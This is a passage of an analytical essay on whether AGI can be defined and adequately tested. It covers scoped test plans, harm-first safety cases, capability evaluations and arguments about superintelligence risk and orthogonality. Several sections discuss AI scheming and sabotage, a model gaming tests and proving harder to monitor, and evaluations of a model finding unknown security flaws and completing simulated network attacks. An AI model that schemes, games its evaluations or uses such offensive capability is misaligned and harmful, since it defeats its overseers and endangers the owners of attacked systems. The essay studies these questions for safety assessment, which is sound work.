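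AGI is harder to define. Globaia's guide to Gebru and Torres's paper lists four conflicting definitions that the two collected. One, from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, is "a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment", which gives a tester no particular environment to start from. Gebru and Torres think existing products already have this problem. They call today's systems "unscoped and thus unsafe", according to a summary by Jaiswal (2025) that shares their paper's title. They add that developers are less likely to document or understand the enormous datasets that such systems require.

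Gebru and Torres also argue that the pursuit of AGI grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics movement through a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL. One of these is transhumanism, the belief that people should enhance themselves with technology. Brennan objects in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Torres treats these ideologies as a single creed, as if anyone who held one must hold them all, but does not address the link to eugenics. The testing argument doesn't depend on this historical claim.

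### Two test plans

Suppose one company makes a program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and another makes an assistant that will attempt anything a user asks. Their test plans might look like this.

| | X-ray program | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Flag a possible collapsed lung for a radiologist to check | Whatever the user wants |
| People affected | Adults in emergency departments | Anyone |
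| Conditions | Frontal X-rays from three makes of machine | Any language and any software, with or without supervision |
| Errors that matter | Missed cases and false alarms | Different for each request |
| Test cases | X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data | No obvious population to sample |
| Pass mark | Misses no more than 5% of collapsed lungs | Different for each use |
| Out of bounds | Children, other kinds of scan | Nothing |

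If the X-ray program misses 30 of 1,000 collapsed lungs, the testers can say that it probably misses between 2% and 4% among similar patients. Kriuk (2026) observes in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* that regulation in medicine, finance and transport depends on such limits. The limits hold only while new cases resemble the test cases and nobody changes the program. But when a hospital buys a fourth make of X-ray machine, its staff know that the test result does not cover that machine.

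The assistant's testers could write an equally good plan for any one use, but they would need a great many. With 50 tasks, 20 kinds of user, 10 languages and 10 sets of software tools, there would be 100,000 combinations. To be 95% confident that serious errors occur in fewer than one case in a hundred, a tester needs about 300 trials of a combination without a serious error. Testing every combination would take about 30 million trials. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, concludes that general models have too many possible applications for anyone to feasibly evaluate their safety without a defined set of operating conditions.

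Testers could avoid most of this work by sampling real requests at random. A few thousand would give a good estimate of the assistant's average error rate. But ordinary users make these requests only after release, and they may use the assistant differently a year later. An average can also hide a rare disaster, since an assistant that handled 99,999 requests well and then helped someone poison a reservoir would still have a very low error rate.

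Khlaaf gives another reason a long record of success may mislead. Hardware often fails at random, so a manufacturer can estimate how long its light bulbs will last by burning a few hundred of them. Software fails when circumstances expose a fault in its design. A model could answer a million cooking questions without error and still have a fault that appears only when someone asks about drug doses.

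Robots that take spoken instructions raise the same difficulty. Engineers usually start a robot's hazard analysis from a fixed list of functions, such as navigating and lifting, and look up the risks of each. *ARGOS* (2026) argues that this fails when a user can ask for anything, since lifting a cushion and lifting a pan of hot oil past a child carry very different risks. It proposes generating safety requirements automatically from combinations of attributes. Software that did this for each new instruction would not need a complete list of uses in advance, but it would have to recognise dangers that nobody had listed.

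Gebru and Torres call AGI "undefined", which could mean that people disagree about the word or that the system has no stated uses. The missing uses cause nearly all of the trouble for testers. That trouble comes from the system's generality, and agreeing on a definition of intelligence wouldn't remove it. A machine that scored high on Legg and Hutter's formula could still act in a huge range of environments, and testers wouldn't know which ones to try. A list of tasks, like the one in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, would show what the developers hoped the machine could do, but not what people would do with it. The makers of the X-ray program can test it without any definition of intelligence because they know what it will be used for.

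### Starting from the harm

Developers of general models now do much of their safety testing by choosing a possible harm and testing for it, instead of starting from a use. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote a safety case arguing that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against the wishes of the people in charge of it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) explains that the three threats DeepMind considered were that the model might sabotage code, research or decisions.

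On this approach, contrary to Gebru and Torres, testers do not always need to know a system's uses. If a model cannot sabotage code even when it tries, it cannot sabotage a bank's or a hospital's code, so testers do not have to list every place it might be used. Similarly, *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) expresses doubt that AGI can be defined precisely enough for a statute, but says that particular capabilities are easier to define and still capture the relevant risks.

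Testers have to think of the right harms. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found no argument that its three threats were the only ones that mattered, and no log of hazards with their causes, consequences and severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that it is still unclear which hazardous events the developers of advanced AI should look for. The paper gives the example of a badly specified goal, which might always be a hazard or might be one only when the system is also superintelligent and scheming. An engineer who knows that a machine will lift car engines can work out that it might drop one. Testers who don't know what a system will be used for have to rely more on past incidents and their own imagination.

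The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by 96 experts, recommends that developers borrow techniques from safety engineering, such as scrutinising every design choice from the first statement of the problem to release. It also found that existing risk assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, finds this unsurprising and argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators and the organisation around them, so nobody can establish it by examining a model alone.

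Arguments from inability also expire. The reviewers want a safety case to state when it stops being valid, in terms of the model's version, where it is used and how capable it is. A company trying to build general intelligence wants to remove its models' inabilities, so each success will tend to invalidate a safety case that relies on them. Once a model can sabotage code, testers have to find out whether it tends to. That may depend on the situation, so they need to know the operating conditions after all.

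A capable model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) warned that an agent with its own goals might treat a test as a game and use it to pursue those goals, whatever the tester wanted to measure. Bruiger thought a machine would have to resemble a living organism to have such goals. That seems too strict, since a system can game a test without being alive. OpenAI, for example, found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor. Testing can also cause damage, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

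OpenAI nevertheless learned something important from testing a general system, and it delayed Astra's release to add more safety tests, so Gebru and Torres would be wrong if they meant that such tests are useless. Their claim is more plausible if "adequately" means to the standard of a railway signal or a reactor, whose engineers must show that they have analysed all the hazards. Failing a hazard test is a good reason to hold a model back, but passing a few such tests is much weaker evidence that it is safe to release.

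### Electricity, computers and narrow systems

Defenders of AGI research can also point out that electricity had more uses than anyone in 1880 could have listed. Engineers tested kettles, fuses and wiring against separate standards rather than testing electricity as a whole. This shows that people can develop a general technology without first proving it safe for every purpose, which counts against the conclusion that researchers should build only scoped systems. However, engineers could test a kettle this way because it had a stated use.

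AI also differs from electricity in how new uses arise. A new use of electricity usually requires a manufacturer to design an appliance, which gives someone a chance to test it. A user can give a general assistant a new job by typing a sentence. Computers are a closer comparison, because a user can install a new program in minutes, but their history is less reassuring. Dobbe warns that general-purpose AI brings the "curse of flexibility", a phrase from software safety that means software is so easy to extend that engineers are tempted to build more than they can analyse.

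Narrow systems can also be dangerous, but that does not refute the testing argument, which holds only that a system needs a stated use to be tested adequately, not that having one makes it safe. Courts and police forces have used single-purpose programs to predict who will commit crimes, often without good evidence that the predictions work. Gebru's best-known research, with Joy Buolamwini in 2018, found that commercial programs for classifying gender from photographs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The programs' stated use helped Buolamwini and Gebru test them, because it defined what counted as a mistake.

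Khlaaf explains why a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still be unsafe. A self-driving car might be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement might forbid it to cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that always reached its lane by cutting in front of cyclists would meet only the first requirement. Similarly, a program that reliably picked out dissidents in a crowd would work as specified, but the harm would come from the specification itself. People can work out what to test by scoping a system, but they also have to ask whether anyone should build it.

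### Building scoped systems

The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* reported that Gebru told a Stanford audience that trying to build AGI is "an inherently unsafe practice" and called for well-scoped, well-defined systems instead. The AI Now Institute has published a similar call for a return to tools built for a specific purpose. Gebru's example is machine translation. According to a student's notes (doabell, *Talk by Dr. Gebru*), she said that a specialised model from the company Lesan performed better than NLLB-200, Meta's model for about 200 languages. Her comparison is about quality, but a translator that makes fewer mistakes is also safer for someone reading a medicine label.

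General-purpose models sometimes outperform specialised ones. They lead the newer ARC tests, and a hospital might one day find that a general model detects collapsed lungs better than a program built for the purpose. Refusing to use it would then lead to avoidable deaths. Khlaaf's proposal would still let developers build general models, but they would write an operational design domain for each application and assess the risks there, so a hospital would test the model only as an X-ray reader. *Defining Operational Conditions* suggests that developers could derive such a domain from data, though experts have traditionally written it by hand.

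The hospital would still depend on a model it does not control. *A Structured Approach* notes that these models change without notice, in ways that users cannot anticipate or verify, so the results of a test in March might not apply in April. Testing each application also does not address risks that arise in the developer's laboratory before any application exists. Dobbe goes further than Khlaaf and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He suggests using simpler models where safety is critical.

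### Six traps

The testing argument concerns finished systems, but a vague goal might also do harm earlier, by leading researchers to choose bad projects. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a paper at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, and they think talk of AGI makes each one worse.

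| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one term for different goals and believe they agree | Journalists and marketers repeat claims about AGI as if everyone knew what it was |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts make claims hard to refute | Researchers called it "imagination" when a model linked particular objects with a wider visual context |
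| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a social or ethical choice as a technical one | Proposals for a universal measure of intelligence do not examine the values behind them |
| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives determine which goals people adopt | Researchers chase top benchmark scores because these bring money and prestige |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone decisions | Most papers that depend on "generality" never define it |
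| Normalised exclusion | Affected communities and other experts have no say in the goals | Image software mistook Black people for gorillas, and still did so more than eight years after the fault came to light |

Generality debt is the closest to Gebru and Torres's argument. The name comes from "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things researchers mean by "general", including doing many tasks, being trainable for any task and coping with unfamiliar data. If a company sells a general assistant without deciding whether it should give medical advice, each patient who asks it about a rash makes that decision for the company.

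An agreed definition would end the illusion of consensus, and it might reduce bad science by making claims easier to refute. It would help much less with the other traps. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that, throughout AI research, incentives distort goals and experts exclude other people. They doubt even ARC, despite Chollet's exact definition, because it gives researchers another score to chase with the press watching. An agreed formula might also make value choices harder to notice, since it would look objective. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mainly give examples of each problem, and they offer no comparison showing that researchers who aim at AGI do worse science than those who don't.

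They make three recommendations. Researchers should describe their scientific, engineering and social goals in specific terms. The field should pursue many goals by many routes, which might mean sharing computing power more evenly instead of using most of it for AGI. More people should help choose the goals, including users, experts from other fields, the workers who label data and those who will live with the results.

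Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit they cannot rule out that a better definition, such as Morris and colleagues' levels, would make AGI a workable goal. But they argue that people who want AGI as a goal usually want one grand vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the term has so much cultural weight that it would encourage hype "no matter how well or poorly defined". If the field must have a single aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

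That aim is at least as vague as AGI, since a casino and a hospital could both claim to benefit people. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would settle such disputes through open and democratic deliberation, with accountability to those who take part. Their proposal is therefore mainly about society's control of the aim, and it would matter even if AGI were perfectly defined. Specific goals may be easier to debate in public, but they are not necessarily safer, as the goal of finding the most addictive slot machine design shows.

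### Who gains from the vagueness

Other critics think the definition stays vague because this suits the people who sell the technology. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call AGI a "vague signifier" for something that will somehow bring endless abundance, and argue that the term helps executives attract investment and public money while avoiding accountability. One of their examples is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who said people should not worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Nobody can check such a promise, because the machine it depends on has no specification. Hanna and Bender also think such promises helped motivate the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

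Their account fits what happened at OpenAI fairly well. When a contract with Microsoft depended on AGI, the two companies reportedly defined it precisely, as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. After the contract no longer depended on AGI, Brockman called it a "spiritual concept". But the profit figure also shows that a precise definition can serve the interests of the companies that write it, perhaps better than a vague one. And even if every seller of AGI were cynical, that would not help a tester determine whether a particular model was dangerous.

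Hanna and Bender are less convincing about the technology itself. Their description of chatbots as proficient only at predicting words from other words is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. A vaguely marketed product can still work, and this arguably makes the lack of accountability more serious, because a capable system can do more damage than a useless one.

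Gabriel Grill (2024), an information researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that the promise of general-purpose AI has led people to create more and more test tasks for it, rather than test a model thoroughly for one task. He thinks these tests measure what products can do but also help win attention, scientific legitimacy and investment. A company may therefore publish hundreds of results without testing its product on the job a particular customer has in mind.

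### Whether the pursuit is premature

A milder criticism is that AGI may be a worthy goal but researchers should not aim at it yet. Kriuk sorts existing definitions into four families, based on the range of tasks a system can do, its ability to learn new tasks, a list of capabilities, or a single underlying mechanism. He finds none sufficient on its own, but his argument does not depend on choosing one.

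Kriuk lists seven problems that any plausible AGI would have to solve, such as learning from little data, keeping old skills while acquiring new ones and knowing the limits of its own knowledge. He argues that most of them are failures to adapt without human help. Researchers can measure adaptation and improve it step by step, which they cannot do with an ill-defined AGI. Those who pursue AGI directly must therefore either solve the same problems under another name or hope that larger models will make solving them unnecessary.

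Kriuk's alternative, artificial adaptive intelligence, is a system that chooses its own settings, such as its architecture and how fast it learns. In the simplest case, a system that chooses 30 of its 100 equally important settings would score 0.3 on his index of adaptivity. This gives researchers a clear target, but the score depends on which settings are listed, and Kriuk accepts that the list is a matter of choice. His case against larger models is also already dated, because he published it in May 2026, four months before Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

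Kriuk's objection concerns how to make progress, so it does little to address worries about safety. The X-ray program's error rate is useful because the program stays the same after the test. Kriuk acknowledges that a system which changes its own behaviour is harder to test in isolation and to combine safely with other software. If researchers followed his advice and succeeded, they would have defined their goal better but built a machine that was harder to test.

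## The case that no definition is needed, either to build intelligence or to fear it

Gebru and Torres object to AGI partly because it is undefined. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also want companies to stop pursuing it, but they think the missing definition makes little difference. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a machine far more capable than people would kill everyone. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they treat "intelligence" as a label for a natural phenomenon that people can observe but do not yet understand well. They point out that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none, and they argue that something about human brains accounts for this whether or not anyone can define it.

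Those who argue that no definition is needed compare intelligence to fire. People made fire long before they understood combustion, so a company might build a superintelligence without being able to say what intelligence is. A forest fire also burns people who know no chemistry, so a superintelligence could kill people who had never agreed on a definition.

The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks companies cannot build what they cannot define. But people knew fire was dangerous because they had seen it burn things, and nobody has seen a superintelligence. The comparison shows that something undefined can do harm, but not that a superintelligence would. To argue that it would, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on further claims, mainly that such machines would pursue ends nobody intended and would take resources that people need to survive. People also learned to manage fire with hearths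 and firebreaks, without understanding its chemistry, because they survived most of their mistakes.

Yudkowsky and Soares do define intelligence, though loosely, as a machine's ability to predict and steer the world, whatever goes on inside it. Turing similarly judged a machine only by its replies. Wang would call theirs a working definition. It identifies what worries them but provides no way to measure it.

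### How training produces abilities nobody specified

Companies can build machines they do not understand because engineers write a program that adjusts a model's numbers, rather than writing its abilities directly. The program uses a method called gradient descent. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, *w*, and answers 2*w* to a question whose correct answer is 6. The program measures the error, calculates which direction of change in *w* would reduce it, and moves *w* slightly that way. If each step raises *w* by a fifth of the gap between the answer and 6, the gap shrinks by 40% each time.

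| Steps taken | *w* | Answer (2*w*) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 16.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 3.60 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 |
| 10 | 2.99 | 5.98 | 0.0006 |

Nobody specified that *w* should be 3. A large language model has billions or more of such numbers, and training adjusts them, first to reduce errors in predicting text and later to earn rewards for completing tasks. Training tends to keep any arrangement of the numbers that helps with this, whatever else it makes possible. For example, a model that keeps track of what each line of a program does can better predict the next line. The same skill may help it notice a line that does something the programmer did not intend.

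In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI experts know a lot about gradient descent but very little about what the resulting numbers do. Engineers who do not know how a model produces its behaviour are less able to shape that behaviour. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI* adds that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. This shows that a blind process can produce intelligence, though evolution took an extremely long time.

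Lacking a definition of intelligence is a different problem from not understanding how an AI works. IBM's engineers wrote Deep Blue by hand without settling what intelligence is, and *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another page of the supplement, points out that people understand all the principles Deep Blue uses. Conversely, everyone could adopt Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence and still not know what the numbers in a language model do. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the danger to this lack of understanding.

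### Asking what a system can do

Someone assessing risks can therefore avoid the word "intelligence" and ask what a particular system can do. DeepMind's tests for sabotage already worked this way. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a well-documented example.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes giving the model a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet, and asking it to find a security flaw. It found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The researchers also had it turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice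 in several hundred attempts.

Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say they did not explicitly train the model to do this, and that the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic wanted a better programmer, and good programmers tend to be good at finding flaws, so the result was hardly a random accident. But the model acquired the ability without anyone having to specify it.

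The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level security challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The Institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, about 20 hours' work for a person. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to establish a precise success rate, but if the true rate were 30%, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

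The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. A network manager can act on this finding, and would learn nothing useful from also being told whether the model is intelligent.

It is harder to test how long a system can work unsupervised. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this measures difficulty, not how long a model can act alone. A model might need only a few hours for a task that takes an expert two days, so a different test is needed to find out whether it can safely run for two days.

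The time horizon is also a poor predictor of success on any one task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR added much longer tasks in November. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

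An assessor does not have to define intelligence, but still has to decide which tasks represent the work in question, so part of the problem of definition comes back. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) conceded that the range of tasks behind it is "not super well-defined", so different reasonable ways of extending the trend could give quite different results.

### Whether fear needs a measure

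José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, had already argued that the debate was moving too fast. In *Warning! Intelligence Not Included* (2017), he wrote that we cannot say much about the perils of superintelligence unless we can measure intelligence effectively. Because machines' abilities are so uneven, someone who predicts that a machine will become dangerous once it is smarter than people hasn't specified when that will be. He added that there is no gold standard of intelligence even among animals.

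Hernández-Orallo also thought the more urgent danger was "infraintelligence", or too little intelligence in machines that act on their own. For example, a cleaning robot that finds a gun may not know what to do with it. More intelligence would help with such mistakes, but not with a machine that understood what people wanted and had no reason to care, which is the case that worries Russell, Yudkowsky and Soares.

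Hernández-Orallo has since helped to develop better measurements. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) note that an average score does little to predict whether a model will answer the next question correctly. A model that scores 79.8% in a mathematics competition may still fail an easy problem. They rate each question on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning it requires, how much it depends on understanding other minds, and how unusual it is. They then rate each model's ability on the same scales.

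Suppose there are only four scales, and a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on them, while a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question requires 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models and 63 tasks. The method predicted success on individual questions better than rival methods, especially on new kinds of task. The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*.

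This work supports Hernández-Orallo's call for measurement, but it measures a list of abilities without having to settle what intelligence is. Assessors could use the list to identify which dangers a model is capable of causing. As with Burnell and colleagues' profiles, assessors would need other tests to find out what the model tends to do, though Zhou and colleagues suggest that others could add scales for these tendencies.

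### The argument that general intelligence is impossible

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think that fears of superintelligence are groundless because nobody can build even an AGI. Their book on the subject came out in 2022, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends it against critics. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
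2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, which for this purpose means that their past behaviour is not a reliable sample of what they will do next.
3. Computers can only run mathematical models, and nobody can construct an adequate model of such a system, whether by hand or by machine learning.
4. So no computer can have general intelligence.

To explain non-ergodicity, Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all possible players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake. Someone who starts with $100 and wins 50 of 100 rounds ends with about 52 cents, while the average over all possible players is about $13,000. The average is therefore a very poor predictor of one player's future.

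This gamble is non-ergodic but easy to model, as the calculation shows, so non-ergodicity alone does not make something impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example does not apply to real complex systems, so their case depends on the claim that those systems have no adequate models.

They answer two theoretical objections. The first is based on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range. They reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, or that human behaviour follows a fixed function. The second is that a computer could in principle simulate a brain because a brain is a physical system. They reply that the simulation would require knowing the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, along with everything the brain interacts with.

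Both replies are reasonable, but they concern the difficulty of copying a brain. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), a response to the book, argues that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that current mathematics can't produce a perfect model, and that an intelligent machine may not need one. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a model of his brain. A machine can also respond well without predicting everything around it, just as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature in weather that nobody can forecast. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation.

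They also predict that machines will not cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material", where tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes. As it stands, the prediction is false. The unknown flaws that Mythos Preview found are a good test, because nobody could have described them in its training data. OpenAI's models also solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

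Landgrebe and Smith could still argue more narrowly that programs, proofs and games have fixed rules and most of human life does not. Some recent results fit this. In METR's November tests, staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But a low score at one date is weak evidence that something is impossible. ARC-AGI-3 looked far out of reach six months before Astra nearly saturated one version of it.

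Landgrebe and Smith's criticism of benchmarks is better supported. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could reproduce some solutions from memory. Memorised solutions raise scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which lowers scores. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks do not prove their thesis.

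Even a sound proof that AGI is impossible would not make current models safe. Mythos Preview can attack a weakly defended network whether or not it could ever keep up with people in social conversation.

### Intelligence and power

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, makes a different objection in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. He accepts that machines may become very intelligent but denies that this would make them very powerful. Los Alamos, where some of the world's best physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while 80% went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. Likewise, a machine with a brilliant plan would still lack an army, a power grid or a supply chain.

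Mukunda adds that intelligence achieves most where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting. Cancer research depends on years-long experiments in living bodies. A better thinker can choose better experiments but cannot make the bodies respond sooner. Progress also tends to get harder. To double the density of their chips, chipmakers now need over 18 times the number of researchers they needed in the early 1970s.

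Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. In their example, a shopping trip takes two hours on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip from 3 hours to 1 hour 12 minutes, but no car could cut it below an hour. They argue, however, that a good enough thinker can often replace a slow experiment with a faster one, run many at once, or find the answer in existing data. For example, the eclipse test of general relativity took eight years to come, but the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

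This reply is convincing for some problems. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has acknowledged that physicists have plenty of theories about particles but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule because researchers kept finding better methods. Those methods eased the bottleneck but did not remove it, since the project still took thirteen years.

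AI research itself provides newer evidence. METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that its models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of help from AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks to further progress. But staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Such self-reports are unreliable, and they don't cover the same period as METR's estimate, but a large gain for individuals and a much smaller one for the company is what one would expect from the shopping trip example.

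AI research is also a favourable case, because much of the work happens on computers and gives fast results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the tasks models can handle in real work are much shorter than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

Mukunda's objection is therefore a strong argument against the idea that a superintelligence could do anything it liked overnight, but a weaker reason not to worry. The physicists' work took only 4% of the budget but led other people to spend the rest, and a machine might persuade, pay or deceive people into doing the same. Some kinds of harm, such as shutting down a hospital's computers, also need few resources.

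### Predicting what nobody can characterise

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people will eventually understand intelligence. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, they describe a hundred burning logs. Nobody can say which fragment of a log will become the first ember to float away, but people know what fire is, why it happens and how to control it. A good theory also has clear limits. A mechanic's account of a car's gears predicts how they turn while the teeth interlock, but it does not cover worn teeth. AI has no comparable theory yet, and they compare the field today to alchemy.

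They say that nobody understands how these machines work, yet they confidently predict that a superintelligence would destroy humanity. These claims can be consistent, since a beginner can predict that Deep Blue will win without being able to predict any of its moves. But the beginner knows that Deep Blue's programmers built it to win. Nobody writes a trained model's aims in the same way, so its capability alone is not enough to predict what it will try to do.

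The capability tests have the same gap. The AI Security Institute measured how often Mythos Preview succeeds in attacking a network when told to. To predict whether it would attack one unasked, testers would have to watch how it behaves in many situations and assume that it would behave similarly in new ones. That assumption is least reliable for a model much more capable than any they have tested. But not knowing how a model works makes it hard to be confident either that it is safe or that it will kill everyone.

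## Whether the argument for danger uses "intelligence" in one sense

If the orthogonality thesis is true, we can't infer what a machine will try to do from how capable it is. Nick Bostrom, who named the thesis in 2012, claims that an agent with more or less any final goal could, in principle, have more or less any level of intelligence. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else, as when someone saves money to buy a house. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. On a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, possible agents could sit almost anywhere.

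A chess program, for instance, looks ahead through possible moves and picks the line with the highest score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same program tries to lose, and every improvement to its search makes it better at losing. Russell writes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

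The words "more or less" exclude a few awkward cases, such as the goal of becoming stupid. The orthogonality thesis is also only about what is possible, so someone could accept it and still expect every real AI to be kind because its developers were careful. An argument from orthogonality to danger also needs the premise that people could not stop a superintelligent machine with a bad goal.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

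In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021), two philosophers at Eindhoven set out what they take to be the standard argument:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it might end the human species.

They call the premise about control the singularity claim. It goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind.

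Müller and Cannon think that the argument's two premises, the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis, are both true on a charitable reading, but that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The argument then fails in the same way as "feathers are light, nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark". In the singularity claim, intelligence is more of what people have, so it includes the ability to examine and revise one's own goals. This is reflective general intelligence. In the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom means instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to an end, which Legg and Hutter's score measures. The argument still fails if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, because orthogonality would then hold only for the instrumental part.

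| Meaning of "intelligence" | People would lose control | Any goal is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective general intelligence | Plausible | Doubtful, since the machine could revise a bad goal |
| Instrumental intelligence | Doubtful, since the machine might not see beyond its task | Plausible |

A sound argument would need one meaning that makes both claims plausible, and Müller and Cannon try each in turn.

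Suppose "intelligence" means reflective general intelligence throughout the argument. People often reflect on their goals, especially when two of them conflict, and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether it was worth doing, and an intellect far beyond ours should be able to wonder the same. A defender of orthogonality would have to say that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, can but don't, never revise a goal as a result, or revise it but fail to act on the revision. Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes do reflect, revise and act accordingly.

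This reply shows that a general intelligence can give up a bad goal, but that is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is only that one could keep such a goal. Many able people have thought for years about terrible aims and kept them. To refute the thesis, Müller and Cannon would have to show that reflection leads every sufficiently intelligent agent away from such aims, but they leave the burden of proof with the other side.

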